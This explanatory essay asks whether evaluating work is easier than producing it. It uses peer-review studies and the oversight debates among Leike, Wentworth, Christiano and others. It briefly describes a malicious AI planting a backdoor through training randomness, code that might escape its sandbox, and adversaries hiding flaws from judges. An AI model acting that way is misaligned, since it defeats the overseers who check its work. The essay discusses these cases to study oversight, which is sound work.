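# Is critiquing easier than producing? What peer review shows

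## What the claim says and how peer review can test it

In peer review, experts criticise a piece of research before a journal publishes it or a conference accepts it. The reviewers did not do the work, and they spend hours on something that took its authors months. Peer review therefore provides a large record of how well people judge expert work from the outside. That record is relevant to the AI safety problem of whether people can still tell if research is sound when an AI system wrote it and people could not have.

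A leading proposal for making very capable AI safe is to let AI agents do a growing share of the safety research while people check the results. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) warn that this could go wrong even if the agents are not trying to deceive anyone. The research might look convincing but contain errors that reviewers miss, and some of it might rest on arguments that people cannot follow.

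One response is critique-based oversight, in which a person supervises an AI system by having other people or other models look for flaws in its output. The supervisor then only has to judge the flaws they report. In an early test at OpenAI, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained language models to summarise texts and to criticise summaries, as described in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. One criticism was that a summary had placed a story in a medieval kingdom when it was set in a video game. Human evaluators who saw the models' criticisms found about 50% more flaws than evaluators working alone. Related schemes have two models argue in front of a judge, or reward a strong model for solutions that a weaker one can check.

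These schemes rely on the asymmetry claim that judging or criticising work is easier than producing work of the same quality. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) stated the general principle that evaluation is easier than generation. This principle depends heavily on what "easier" means.

### Three versions of the claim

The weakest version of the claim is that critiquing takes less time than producing. LeBlanc, Barnes and colleagues surveyed 308 journal reviewers for *Scientific sinkhole* (2023) and found that a first review took a median of four hours and a review of a revised manuscript took two. Hardly anyone produces a publishable study in four hours, so this version is almost self-evident. But it doesn't show that critiquing well is easier, since a reviewer could reach a verdict even faster by tossing a coin.

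A more interesting reading of the claim holds skill equal, so that the same person or model checks a finished attempt more reliably than they do the task themselves. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, tested this for simple facts, where producing means answering "What is the capital of France?" and checking means answering "Is Paris the capital of France?" They taught invented facts to four families of language models, at two sizes each, and the models consistently learned to check a fact before they could produce it.

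Even here the comparison needs care, because if nine statements in ten are true, a checker can score 90% by answering "true" every time, without checking anything. Davidson and colleagues therefore subtract max(*α*, 1 − *α*) from the checking score, where *α* is the share of statements that are false. The result is the gain over always giving the more common answer. They also found a case where the models did worse at checking than at producing. After further training had replaced an old fact with a new one, the models produced only the new answer but accepted both when asked to check. The researchers also caution that the term "generation-verification gap" is used for several different things: recognising a fact, checking the solution to a hard computation, and telling good prose from bad. Judging a research paper can involve all of these, so a result about capitals is limited evidence about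 peer review.

Oversight of advanced AI needs an even stronger version of this claim, in which a weaker judge can supervise a more capable producer. If checking is slightly easier than producing at equal skill, the judge can be slightly weaker than the producer, but how much weaker has to be measured. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) offers some encouraging evidence. Criticisms from a weak model improved a stronger model's answers on reasoning and alignment tests, although the result depended heavily on the quality of the criticisms. The weak model only had to suggest a useful revision, not solve the task or judge the whole answer. However, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a study of four oversight games by Engels and colleagues, which found that overseers succeeded less often in every game as the system they oversaw grew stronger.

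Peer review provides direct evidence on the version of the claim that concerns time. Its evidence on the version about equal skill is weaker, because reviewers and authors come from roughly the same population but rarely do the same task. It is least useful for testing the version about weak judges and strong producers, because reviewers are meant to be the authors' peers.

### Four tasks that share the name "evaluation"

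Evaluating research can mean ranking one work against another, finding a flaw unaided, confirming a flaw that someone else has pointed out, or certifying that no serious flaw remains. These four tasks can differ greatly, as an invented example shows.

A hospital tests a drug on 200 patients, half of whom get a placebo. The researchers give the drug to patients admitted on even dates and the placebo to those admitted on odd dates, but they report that they assigned patients at random. The doctors can tell which treatment the next patient will get, and some of them delay admitting frail patients by a day to keep them off the new drug. The placebo group ends up frailer, which makes the drug look better than it is.

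If an editor compares this report with one that describes its trial's randomisation in detail, the editor may well prefer the second, and be right, without knowing that anything went wrong in the first trial. General signs of care can lead to the right ranking, but they can also mislead. In *Tampered ML*, Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues (2026) built 1,858 pairs of machine-learning experiment plans, each pairing a plan from a published paper with a copy that had a methodological flaw added. The typical edit changed 2% of the text, and the researchers had already removed pairs that a panel of models found easy. The best models picked the sounder plan in both presentation orders about 78 to 79% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. When models chose wrongly, it was often because the flawed plan looked more specific or more conventional.

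Finding the flaw unaided is harder. The reviewer of the drug trial has only the report, which includes a table describing the two groups. Suppose the average age is 62 in the drug group and 66 in the placebo group, with a standard deviation of 12 years. Under proper randomisation, chance would produce a gap of four years or more in about 2% of trials. That looks suspicious on its own, but the table lists ten characteristics. If they were independent, about one in six properly randomised trials would show at least one gap that unlikely, so a careful reviewer could reasonably let it pass.

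The statistical approach works better across many trials. *Distribution of combined p-values for baseline variables in a consecutive sample* recounts how, in 2012, the anaesthetist John Carlisle examined one researcher's trials and reported that their patient tables, taken together, were very unlikely to have come from random assignment. An investigation followed, and journals retracted 172 of the researcher's papers.

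Suppose a nurse from the ward writes to the editor of the drug trial to explain about the dates. Anyone with a list of admission dates and treatments could confirm the flaw in ten minutes without statistics, but nobody could confirm it without the list. The age table would lend the nurse's account some support, but it could not establish the cause. *Accuracy and distribution of baseline categorical variables and p-values* makes the general point that the numbers in published trials can show a pattern inconsistent with randomisation, but only an investigation can find out whether error or fraud produced it.

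To certify the trial, the reviewer would have to rule out the faulty assignment and everything else that might be wrong, such as patients dropped from the analysis, outcomes swapped after the fact or fabricated records. A critic can stop after confirming one fatal flaw, but a certifier who has found none still does not know whether to stop looking. There is reason to look, since the study of combined p-values cites estimates that about a quarter of all randomised trials have serious flaws.

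Critique-based oversight splits these tasks between the critic, who finds flaws, and the human supervisor, who confirms them. Confirming is the task most likely to be easy. But relying on a piece of AI research requires something close to certification, and a supervisor gets that only if the critic rarely misses anything. A judge can also reach the correct verdict for the wrong reason. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) complain in *FindTheFlaws* that most oversight experiments score only whether the judge accepts or rejects an answer. Under that scoring, a judge who rejects a flawed solution because of an imaginary flaw gets full marks.

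### How journals and conferences review papers

A journal editor reads the submission first and may reject it immediately. Otherwise the editor sends it to outside experts, who write comments and usually recommend a decision. *Responsibilities in the Submission and Peer-Review Process*, guidance from the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors (ICMJE), leaves the decision to the editor, who need not follow the reviewers' recommendations and may reject a sound paper because it does not suit the journal.

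Most reviewers are unpaid, and 87.5% of those surveyed by LeBlanc and colleagues had never received any compensation. That survey recruited mainly through social media and 44% of its respondents were in Canada, but its figure of four hours per review is close to the five hours that the reviewing platform Publons reported for 2016. *A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) estimates that reviewers spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020. Willing reviewers are getting harder to find. In one large submission system, reviewers accepted 43% of invitations in 2018 and 22% in 2024, according to NISO's *New Report Highlights Trends and Challenges in Peer Review* (2026). More than half of the reviewers surveyed for the same report use AI somewhere in the process.

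Reviewers see different amounts of a trial's data depending on the journal. Some medical journals have an independent statistician analyse the data before they accept a paper, while others only ask the authors whether the data are available. According to *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting trials, most randomised trials' authors do not share their data. *Ask, and it shall be given you* (Bramley, 2024) describes how editors at the journal *Anaesthesia* spent nine months requesting anonymised patient records and code for every trial under review. Nobody had previously studied whether journals could get these in time for the review. Reviewers therefore usually judge the report of a trial without seeing the trial's records, such as the hospital's list of admission dates.

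Machine learning researchers publish much of their work through conferences, which review thousands of papers at once against a deadline. Under the handbook of NeurIPS (2026), one of the largest conferences, authors and reviewers are not told each other's names. The handbook encourages authors to submit code, but reviewers need not read any supplementary material. They score each paper for quality, clarity, significance and originality, then give an overall score and rate their own confidence from 1 to 5. Only reviewers who choose 5 declare that they checked the mathematics and other details carefully, and those who choose 3, "fairly confident", declare that they did not. After the authors reply and the reviewers discuss the paper, an area chair (a researcher who oversees the reviews of a batch of papers) and a more senior colleague decide whether to accept it.

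This limits what anyone can infer from the results. Acceptance decisions depend on novelty and importance as well as soundness. A reviewer may miss an error because it was too hard to find or because they never looked for it. Poor performance is mainly evidence of how well reviewers do in a few unpaid hours with a manuscript, and they might do better with more time or better access.

### What the studies can measure

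Recall and precision measure how good a critic is. Recall is the share of a work's real flaws that the critic reports, and precision is the share of the reported flaws that are real. If a manuscript has ten real flaws and a reviewer makes six criticisms, three of them correct, the reviewer's recall is 30% and precision is 50%. Either measure is easy to raise alone. A reviewer who objects to every sentence will miss few flaws but be wrong most of the time, while one who makes a single correct objection has perfect precision but only 10% recall. An overseer needs both, because low recall leaves flaws unreported and low precision makes the real ones hard to pick out from the false alarms.

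Many studies of peer review measure neither. They give the same manuscripts to separate reviewers or committees and count how often the verdicts match, often using kappa, a statistic that corrects for matches expected by chance. Matching verdicts can still be inaccurate, since two reviewers of the drug trial who both trusted the word "random" would agree and both be wrong. Disagreement is more informative when a question has a right answer, because one of the two reviewers must be mistaken. If they disagree about the soundness of 40% of papers, their error rates must average at least 20%. But much of reviewing is what Bowkis and colleagues call a fuzzy task, one without clear criteria for success, on which competent judges may differ. For example, two reviewers can see the same flaws and disagree about whether the paper is worth publishing.

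Planting errors tests the claim more directly. Researchers put known flaws into a manuscript and see which ones the reviewers report. Leike recommends a similar design for testing AI oversight, in which experimenters add a subtle flaw to an answer, randomly show evaluators either the original or the altered version, and see whether they find the flaw. This design measures recall only for the planted flaws. It doesn't measure precision, because a reviewer's other complaints may concern real mistakes in the original manuscript, and the experimenters have no answer key for those.

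Planted flaws may also differ from natural ones. Leike conceded that the flaws people insert are not always hard to spot. Natural flaws have already survived the authors' own checking. Some planted flaws may not be flaws at all. Ebadian and colleagues had graduate-level researchers check a sample of their pairs and estimated that 86% were valid.

Neither kind of study compares how well the same person checks work and produces it. A reviewer who misses seven of ten planted errors is still more reliable at checking than at producing if they would have made nine of those errors as an author, but less reliable if they would have made only two. To find out, researchers would have to give the same people both tasks, on material of equal difficulty, and count the errors in each.

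## The case that critiquing is easier than producing

In *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach* (2022), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, argues that in many fields, evaluating work takes much less effort than doing it. His examples come from formal problems, sport, consumer products, jobs and academic research. His plan was to have AI do alignment research, meaning research on making AI systems act as people intend, while people evaluate it. This would speed up research only if evaluating it took much less effort than doing it.

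### Leike's examples

For some formal problems, a computer can quickly check a solution but, as far as anyone knows, cannot quickly find one. Most computer scientists believe the conjecture that P ≠ NP, which would make this gap real for a large class of problems. Leike adds that the gap also appears in practice with the algorithms known so far, for instance in searching for proofs.

Leike argues from sport that a game is only worth watching if most spectators can tell who is winning, and only interesting as a competition if few people can play it as well as the competitors. In his 2023 talk, he pointed out that a spectator can see who won at chess without understanding the winner's strategy. But the rules of chess determine who won, and research has no equivalent rules.

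Comparing smartphones is also much easier than building a better one. Leike concedes that there are exceptions, such as nutritional supplements, which often lack the benefits or even the ingredients that their makers claim. Buyers would need expensive laboratory equipment to check, so many poor products are sold. Someone who reviews a clinical trial without its patient records is in a similar position.

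Leike argues that employers can't practically spend as long evaluating an employee's work as the employee spends doing it. If quicker evaluation were uninformative, promotions and dismissals would be random, and companies that skipped evaluation would outcompete those that did it. At most, this shows that quicker evaluation is worth the time it takes. An employer can also wait for months of results, whereas a reviewer has to judge a paper before anyone has built on it.

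Leike admits that academic research is hard to evaluate, but he thinks people overlook how well peer review does for the effort it takes. He estimates that writing a NeurIPS paper takes over 1,000 hours, while reviewing it takes 12 (four reviews of three hours each). In an experiment at NeurIPS, two committees judged the same papers separately and agreed on 77% of decisions to accept or reject. They agreed 94% of the time on accepting the papers rated highly enough for a talk. For comparison, Leike says that people who labelled the same AI outputs for OpenAI agreed about 70 to 80% of the time.

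Whether 77% is high depends on how often the committees would have agreed by chance. The hours also cover different work, since authors spend many of theirs running experiments that reviewers do not repeat. Leike concludes only that the principle seems to hold "at least for the task of writing a paper that gets into NeurIPS". He doesn't think this proves the same for alignment research, but he asks sceptics to be consistent, since people would have counted it against him if reviewers had agreed no more often than chance.

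Even frequent mistakes by evaluators don't refute the claim, because critiquing can be difficult and still be easier than producing. A commenter in *a minimal viable product for alignment*, an online discussion of Leike's plan, says that in mathematics, computer science and physics, recognising a robust formulation of a problem is much easier than coming up with one. Another participant found this convincing but noted that people have compared alignment to philosophy, where the concepts are much fuzzier.

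### Leike's exceptions

Leike lists several tasks for which the principle fails or might fail. Signing your name is easier than telling whether a scribble is your signature. Encrypting a picture of a dog is easy, but telling whether some scrambled data is an encrypted picture of a dog is very hard. Cryptography also has examples that support the principle. An audience member at Leike's talk observed that a digital signature is very hard to produce without the secret key, yet anyone can verify it. Cryptographers designed digital signatures to be easy to check, but nobody designed handwriting for that purpose.

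Work designed to fool the evaluator may be much harder to judge than honest work. Leike gives the example of a malicious AI system that writes code for training another model. The system plants a backdoor, a hidden way to trigger bad behaviour, by controlling only the random numbers used in training. A human evaluator who did not know this was possible would miss it. Leike suspects that even deceptive work might be easier to evaluate than to produce, but he leaves the question open.

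He is also unsure about code that evaluators can't safely run because it might try to break out of its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it. Evaluators then lose an easy way to test the code and have to find any hidden flaw by reading. Leike accepts that rewriting the code from scratch could be easier. He cites Rice's theorem, which implies that no method can decide, for every possible program, whether it has such a flaw.

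For such cases, Leike proposes discarding whatever people cannot rigorously evaluate. Suppose an AI system writes code that works only if a certain number is prime, but cannot give evidence that it is. The overseers would discard the code, even though it might be fine, and use something slower. This loss is acceptable if enough other work passes. However, the approach requires evaluators to recognize when they cannot evaluate something, and in the backdoor example they do not.

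Critique-based oversight would extend what people can evaluate. In research, it would let people use any work whose flaws they would recognise once a model had pointed them out. In the talk, Leike said that a core difficulty is knowing whether a given piece of research meets that condition.

### The search argument

There is also a general argument that does not rely on examples. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) argues that anyone who can check solutions can also produce them, by proposing candidates and testing each one. The extra effort of producing a solution, compared with checking one, is therefore the effort of searching for it.

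Suppose one candidate in 200 is good, a check takes a minute and is always right, and proposing candidates takes no time. A search then takes 200 checks on average, or three hours and 20 minutes, so producing a good candidate this way takes 200 times as long as checking one. Half of all searches finish within about 139 minutes, but one in twenty takes longer than about ten hours.

The gap between producing and checking depends on what share of the candidates are good. If each check takes a minute and half the candidates are good, the search takes two minutes on average, and producing is not much harder than checking. If only one in a million is good, the search takes nearly two years of non-stop checking. Part of being an expert is having better first ideas, so the gap should be smaller for experts than for novices.

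The argument only puts an upper limit on how much work producing takes. It does not prove that producing is harder, because there may be a direct method that needs no search, as there is for adding two numbers.

A related argument is that checking should be at most slightly harder than producing when a question has a single right answer, because someone who can work out the answer can check another person's by working it out again and comparing the two. But two sound papers on the same question may use different methods and data, so writing your own paper would not tell you whether the other one is sound. Research could therefore be harder to check than to produce.

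The search argument also needs a very reliable checker. Suppose one candidate in 200 is good, and the checker passes every good candidate but also 1% of the bad ones. Out of 200 candidates, it passes the good one and, on average, about two bad ones, so about two-thirds of what it accepts is bad. For nine in ten accepted candidates to be good, it could pass only about one bad candidate in 1,800.

An unreliable checker can still raise average quality. Motwani and colleagues had a language model write several stories from the same prompt, compare them in pairs and pick the best. A stronger model, acting as judge, preferred the picks to single attempts more than half the time, even when the first model had only two stories to choose from, and the advantage grew with the number of stories. However, the first model only had to rank its own stories, not describe their flaws.

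### P versus NP

The search argument leaves open whether a cleverer method could always avoid the search. P versus NP is the mathematical version of that question. P is the class of problems that a computer can solve in polynomial time, meaning the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check in polynomial time. Every problem in P is also in NP, but nobody knows whether the two classes are the same.

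*Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. A computer can quickly check a proposed list by looking up 44,850 pairs, but nobody knows a way to find such a list that is significantly faster than trying every group of 300. Fortnow believes that P ≠ NP, but in December 2026 he saw no good approach to proving it.

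Even a proof that P ≠ NP would reveal little about checking research, because it would only rule out a fast method that solves every instance of certain problems. Most of the instances people care about could still be easy. Fortnow notes in *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) that existing tools can often solve or closely approximate practical instances of problems that are hard in theory. Conversely, if P = NP, the algorithms for these problems could still be too slow to use.

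If P = NP, an algorithm could efficiently find a proof of any theorem whose formal proof is not too long. Nobody has settled whether P = NP, but producing proofs has still become much easier. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow observes that AI models now find proofs, which he had not expected four years earlier.

The definition of NP also covers only part of a reviewer's job. Checking a list of 300 mutual friends is quick, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove that no such group exists. Similarly, confirming a flaw in a paper is easier than certifying that it has none.

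### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

A stronger conjecture about the gap turned out to be false in October 2026. It concerned 3-SAT, a puzzle about setting switches to satisfy a list of rules. Each rule gives positions for three switches, and at least one of them must be in its given position. Checking a proposed setting takes one pass through the rules. A puzzle with *n* switches has 2ⁿ settings to search, although cleverer methods can skip many of them.

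In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis. It states that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps in the worst case, where *n* is the number of variables and *c* is some fixed number greater than zero (Fortnow, *The Exponential Time Refutation*, 2026). OpenAI announced a refutation, and Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) gives another. In these algorithms the exponent grows more slowly than *n*, so each extra variable increases the running time by a percentage that shrinks towards zero as the formula grows.

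The gap between checking and solving 3-SAT is therefore smaller than researchers had assumed for 27 years, but it remains, since the new bounds still grow faster than any polynomial. The result does not extend to NP problems in general, and Fortnow notes that it gives nothing new for the travelling salesman problem. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that OpenAI's algorithm still searches exhaustively on every input small enough to fit in any computer's memory, so the result changes nothing in practice. But the refutation does weaken one of Leike's arguments, because people's failure to think of a fast method is limited evidence that none exists.

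The refutation was also easier for software to check than for people. Anthropic reports that an internal model found its core algorithm with no human input, and that the result has a formal proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Yet the paper carries the label "Human understanding: some parts". 许 (2026), in the China Science Daily newspaper report *OpenAI用AI反驳了支撑计算机科学近30年的基础性假设*, writes that Impagliazzo, who helped verify OpenAI's proof, called the first version he received completely unreadable. His team produced a clearer version before publication and planned a working group to write a fully readable one, with review meetings continuing into 2027.

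Even with Lean, a person has to make sure that the computer checked the right statement. Szeider did this for OpenAI's proof and found that the formal statement was correct, though its bound was slightly weaker than the paper's. A clinical trial has no formal proof to check, so reviewers have to rely on reading.

### Which tasks are easy to check

The AI researcher Jason Wei treats the gap as varying from task to task. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), he proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. He lists five properties that make a task verifiable, and a paper under peer review has few of them.

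| Property | Wei's requirement | A paper under peer review |
|---|---|---|
| Objective truth | Everyone agrees what a good solution is | Competent reviewers can disagree about a paper's worth |
| Fast to verify | A check takes a few seconds | A first review takes about four hours |
| Scalable to verify | One can check many solutions at once | Each paper needs its own willing experts |
| Low noise | The result of the check closely tracks quality | Reviewers miss errors and rarely see the raw data |
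| Continuous reward | It is easy to rank many solutions to one problem | Reviewers give scores, but most papers tackle different problems |

Wei gives sudoku as an example of a task that is far easier to check than to do. Adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as much work to check as to do. Some tasks are harder to check than to do. Fact-checking every statement in an essay can take longer than writing it. Anyone can propose a diet of only bison and broccoli, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years. Reviewers of a diet trial avoid most of that work because the researchers have already run the trial, but the reviewers depend on the researchers' account of it.

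Wei also points out that people can make a task easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes a maths competition trivial to mark, and good tests let a programmer check code without reading every line. Giving reviewers the patient records and analysis code from a trial would help similarly, although nobody has an answer key for a new scientific question.

His law also suggests that we should be cautious about using AI's successes as evidence for the asymmetry claim. Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past decade have the first four properties, and that benchmarks without them would have trouble becoming popular. Researchers have therefore mostly measured AI on tasks that are easy to check.

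### Whether researchers could otherwise convince each other

Another of Leike's arguments applies to human research as much as to AI research. If alignment research were no easier to evaluate than to produce, a person who solved the problem could not convince anyone else, because others could not tell whether the solution was any good. Every AI developer would have to find it independently, a prospect Leike called "rough and also weird" in the talk.

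Sceptics of this argument have to explain how scientists learn from each other's work if evaluating it is so hard. Part of the explanation is that, besides evaluating the work, scientists consider a colleague's track record, usually assume that any mistakes are honest, and have years to see whether a result holds up. An AI system trained to produce convincing research would not deserve the same trust, and its overseers might need a verdict within days. People can also convince each other of false claims, so successful persuasion is weak evidence of accurate evaluation.

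Leike, now at Anthropic, makes a more limited claim in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). He expects people to be able to understand the work of an automated alignment researcher that is about as good as they are, because alignment research is their own field. He does not expect current methods to work the same way once models act in ways that people can no longer follow. Some alignment research now has measurable results, which makes it easier to check. But he reports little progress on hard fuzzy tasks, which were the focus of his team's work on AI oversight for much of 2025.

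## The case that it is not easier in general

Critics of the asymmetry claim argue that its supporters take their examples from tasks that happen to be easy to check. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth makes this objection in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022). He thinks people who have spent a lot of time on P versus NP get their intuition from cases such as passwords, which are easier to verify than to guess. But a problem belongs to NP only if a computer can quickly check its solutions. P ≠ NP, if true, would therefore show only that checking is easier than producing for some of the problems where checking is easy. It would not show how common such problems are.

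### The halting problem

Wentworth's counterexample uses computer programs that halt, meaning that they eventually stop running. Writing one is trivial, since a single line that prints "hello" will do, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts.

The proof goes back to Alan Turing's work in 1936. If someone had a checker that could correctly report whether any program halts, they could write a program called Contrary that runs the checker on Contrary's own code and does the opposite of what the checker reports. Contrary would run forever if the checker reported that it halts, and halt if the checker reported that it runs forever. The checker would be wrong either way, so it cannot exist.

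Several commenters on Wentworth's post objected that he had compared producing one program with checking all of them. The one-line program is as easy to check as to write, and nobody can produce a complete list of the programs that halt. A peer reviewer also judges one paper at a time, although the authors choose which paper the reviewer sees.

One commenter offered an example that avoids this problem. A semiprime is the product of two prime numbers, so anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, such as 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone given only 8,633 has to search for its factors, and trying the primes in order would take 24 attempts to find one. For numbers with many hundreds of digits, no publicly known method can find the factors quickly on an ordinary computer.

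But if the producer reveals the two factors, checking becomes quick again. Another commenter generalized that a judge can require evidence along with the work and send back anything whose evidence is too hard to follow. This works well when short, conclusive evidence exists, but even a clinical trial's full patient records do not prove the trial sound the way two factors prove a number semiprime.

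### Borderline cases and adversaries

The alignment researcher Paul Christiano replied to Wentworth that most people's intuition comes from everyday experience, where reviewing papers is easier than writing them and catching a fraud often takes a tiny fraction of the effort that went into it. He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases can be hard to judge, as they can be with piles of sand. Someone who has to make a pile more than six inches tall can make a 12-inch pile and be sure of succeeding. A judge who receives a pile 6.0000001 inches tall would need very precise instruments and an exact definition of "tall" to assess it, but can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, a client who asks for a program that halts can reject any program whose behaviour is unclear.

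Wentworth answered that this strategy looks less promising against an adversary. The judge has to handle every possible input, and an adversary will look for one that fools the judge. For example, someone could hide an upturned bucket under a thin layer of sand. The judge would see a tall pile and have no reason to ask for another.

Christiano agreed that an attacker has an advantage, because the attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to search everywhere. However, he argued that people can usually confirm a flaw once someone has pointed it out, and AI systems could do the searching. He looked at results from the Underhanded C Contest, in which programmers write innocent-looking code that does something harmful, and found that a layperson could recognise an attack fairly quickly once someone pointed it out. He asked for examples of security holes that remain hard to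 confirm even then.

Wentworth thought the lack of such examples was very weak evidence, because people would mostly fail to recognise them. He suggested that unreliable juries show that ordinary people often cannot tell when one lawyer has found a real flaw in another's case. A commenter pointed out that juries might be unreliable for other reasons, such as misunderstanding or ignoring the legal criteria.

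Christiano has the stronger argument in this exchange about software. He noted that researchers can look for flaws that take one hour, ten hours or 100 hours to notice, and don't need a flaw that is impossible to recognise. If people disagree about whether a security hole is real, someone can settle it by using the hole to attack the system. Few disputes about research papers can be settled so quickly.

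In 1879, the mathematician Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring regions have different colours. Mathematicians generally accepted it until 1890, when Percy Heawood published a map on which Kempe's method failed. Finding the flaw took 11 years, but other mathematicians could then check Heawood's map for themselves.

Certification remains a problem. A commenter on Wentworth's post pointed out that people could confirm and fix every problem an AI system reports and still have no reason to trust it when it reports none.

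### Easier and easy enough

Wentworth argued that reviewing papers is easier than writing them only because reviewers do not have to catch every problem. He expected that almost nobody would consider themselves competent to review if the penalty for missing a problem were death. Christiano replied that nobody would be competent to write papers either if the penalty for including an error were death. His reply defends the comparison between the two tasks, but it also implies that neither authors nor reviewers are reliable enough for those stakes.

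Even if evaluation is easier than production, it may not be easy enough. Suppose one AI-written paper in five has a fatal flaw, and reviewers catch 60% of the flawed papers without rejecting any sound ones. One in 11 of the accepted papers is then flawed. If a safety decision needs ten accepted papers to all be sound, and the flaws are independent, there is about a 39% chance that they are. Without review, the chance would be about 11%. Review helps, but the decision would still probably rest on at least one flawed paper.

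Christiano argued that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability" of catching fraud, not near certainty. This is plausible if overseers can respond to a discovered fraud before it does much damage, but less so if a single undetected fraud could be disastrous.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth attributes most of his disagreement with Christiano about AI to this issue. His best guess is that Christiano thinks verification is generally easy and therefore expects people to be able to delegate alignment research to AI. A commenter objected that Christiano's side is making a narrower claim, that under many important conditions evaluating something takes less work than producing something equally complex. Undetected defects in a product would refute this claim only if making a better product from scratch were easier than noticing the defects.

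### Flaws that nobody knows to look for

Wentworth believes that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as his keyboard, carpet or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he had not noticed but would gladly have paid to fix. For instance, a chair and desk can hold someone's neck at an awkward angle, but the pain comes hours later and its cause is not obvious. Since buyers do not consider such flaws when they choose a product, manufacturers have little incentive to remove them. He expects delegated alignment research to go wrong in the same way, because the people who commission it will not know what to look for.

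A commenter on the same post had the opposite experience with popular products. When he learned more about them, he mostly discovered clever design choices he had not appreciated. He added that a buyer with little time can still choose well, even if an expert with far more time could improve the product. Neither he nor Wentworth offers systematic data. Wentworth says his view is testable, but that testing it would take a great deal of work because it requires researching many different things in depth.

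Wentworth also gives the example of a biology paper claiming that a certain protein mediates inflammation after skull surgery. A reader can look for suspicious statistics or clumsily invented data, but the paper does not contain enough information for that reader, or a second one, to tell reliably whether the result is correct.

Testing a product and fixing whatever goes wrong does not fully solve this problem. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022), Wentworth points out that this process generally does not reveal failures that do not occur during testing. He imagines a medieval lord at war with someone who knows how to make gunpowder. The lord can watch the preparations, but they do not look especially dangerous, so he does not know what to ask about.

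Wentworth says that most real-world problems are outside NP, including choosing the best refrigerator for one's long-term values. A commenter replied that NP contains only precisely stated computational questions, and choosing a refrigerator is not one. The main difficulty is saying what would count as the right answer.

### Fuzzy tasks

Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute make this difficulty central to their case against relying on human review. They contrast fuzzy tasks with crisp ones, which have clear criteria for success and answers that experts reliably agree on. They count writing code for an experiment as crisp and deciding what a research paper implies as fuzzy.

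A fuzzy task can still be easy to judge. Almost anyone can tell whether a photograph contains a bus, even though it is hard to specify how they do it. Bowkis and colleagues worry about fuzzy tasks that are also hard to supervise, meaning that human judgement of the results is systematically flawed.

Additional reviewers help less when they tend to make the same mistakes. Suppose each reviewer has a 40% chance of missing a certain flaw. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that five reviewers all miss it is only about 1%. But if they miss it because they were all taught the same mistaken theory, the fifth reviewer is no more likely to notice it than the first.

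Bowkis and colleagues give the example of the luminiferous aether, a substance through which light waves were supposed to travel. Physicists widely accepted it in the nineteenth century without good evidence, and abandoned it only after Albert Michelson and Edward Morley's 1887 experiments and Einstein's 1905 theory of special relativity. The example shows that an entire field can share an error for decades, but not that judging theories is harder than producing them, because the physicists who proposed theories and those who judged them both believed in the aether.

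Science has progressed despite such mistakes because researchers build on each other's work, find that some of it fails and revise it. According to Bowkis and colleagues, this works well in physics, where hypotheses are easy to test, and less well in psychology, where they are hard to verify with confidence. Physics can therefore progress even when peer review misses some errors.

They argue that alignment research cannot rely on the same process. Researchers cannot safely test whether a very capable AI system would do serious harm by giving it the chance. They have to judge its safety from indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models. If they wrongly conclude that the system is safe, they may deploy it before anyone finds the mistake, and the consequences could be catastrophic.

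Combining the evidence is also hard to supervise. Suppose ten papers each conclude that a new system is safe, and each would have a 20% chance of reaching that conclusion about a dangerous one. If their errors were independent, the chance of all ten being wrong about a dangerous system would be about one in ten million. But suppose they all rely on one theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 5% chance that the theory is false and makes all ten wrong. Then the chance of all ten being wrong is at least 5%, even if every paper accurately reports its own experiment.

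Christiano is more hopeful about feedback. He argues that researchers can almost certainly study some of the relevant failures in a controlled setting beforehand and measure whether their remedies work. Bowkis and colleagues accept that researchers can test their methods on current models, but warn that the methods may stop working on models more capable than people.

Their argument is mainly about whether human judgement is good enough. They expect some errors in these tasks to go undetected whether people or AI systems do the research, though they also give reasons why AI systems' errors may be harder to catch. Someone could accept all of this and still believe that judging alignment research is easier than doing it.

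### Questions that evidence can address

Both sides agree that some work is easier to check than to produce, and that judges miss flaws. Much of their remaining disagreement depends on facts that researchers can measure.

- Do judgements carry signal? If separate reviewers agree more often than chance, that supports Leike's side, though only weakly.
- Do reviewers find serious flaws? Wentworth's argument predicts that they will often miss problems they did not think to look for, even when the paper contains enough information to reveal them.
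- Must a critic be as skilled as the producer? If so, people cannot supervise more capable AI systems without help. Bowkis and colleagues propose testing non-experts on tasks that experts can already judge, to measure how much different methods of oversight help them.
- Is confirming a flaw much easier than finding it? Leike expects so for bugs in code, and Christiano's reply about security holes depends on it. If people often reject correct criticisms or accept false ones, better AI critics will be of limited use.
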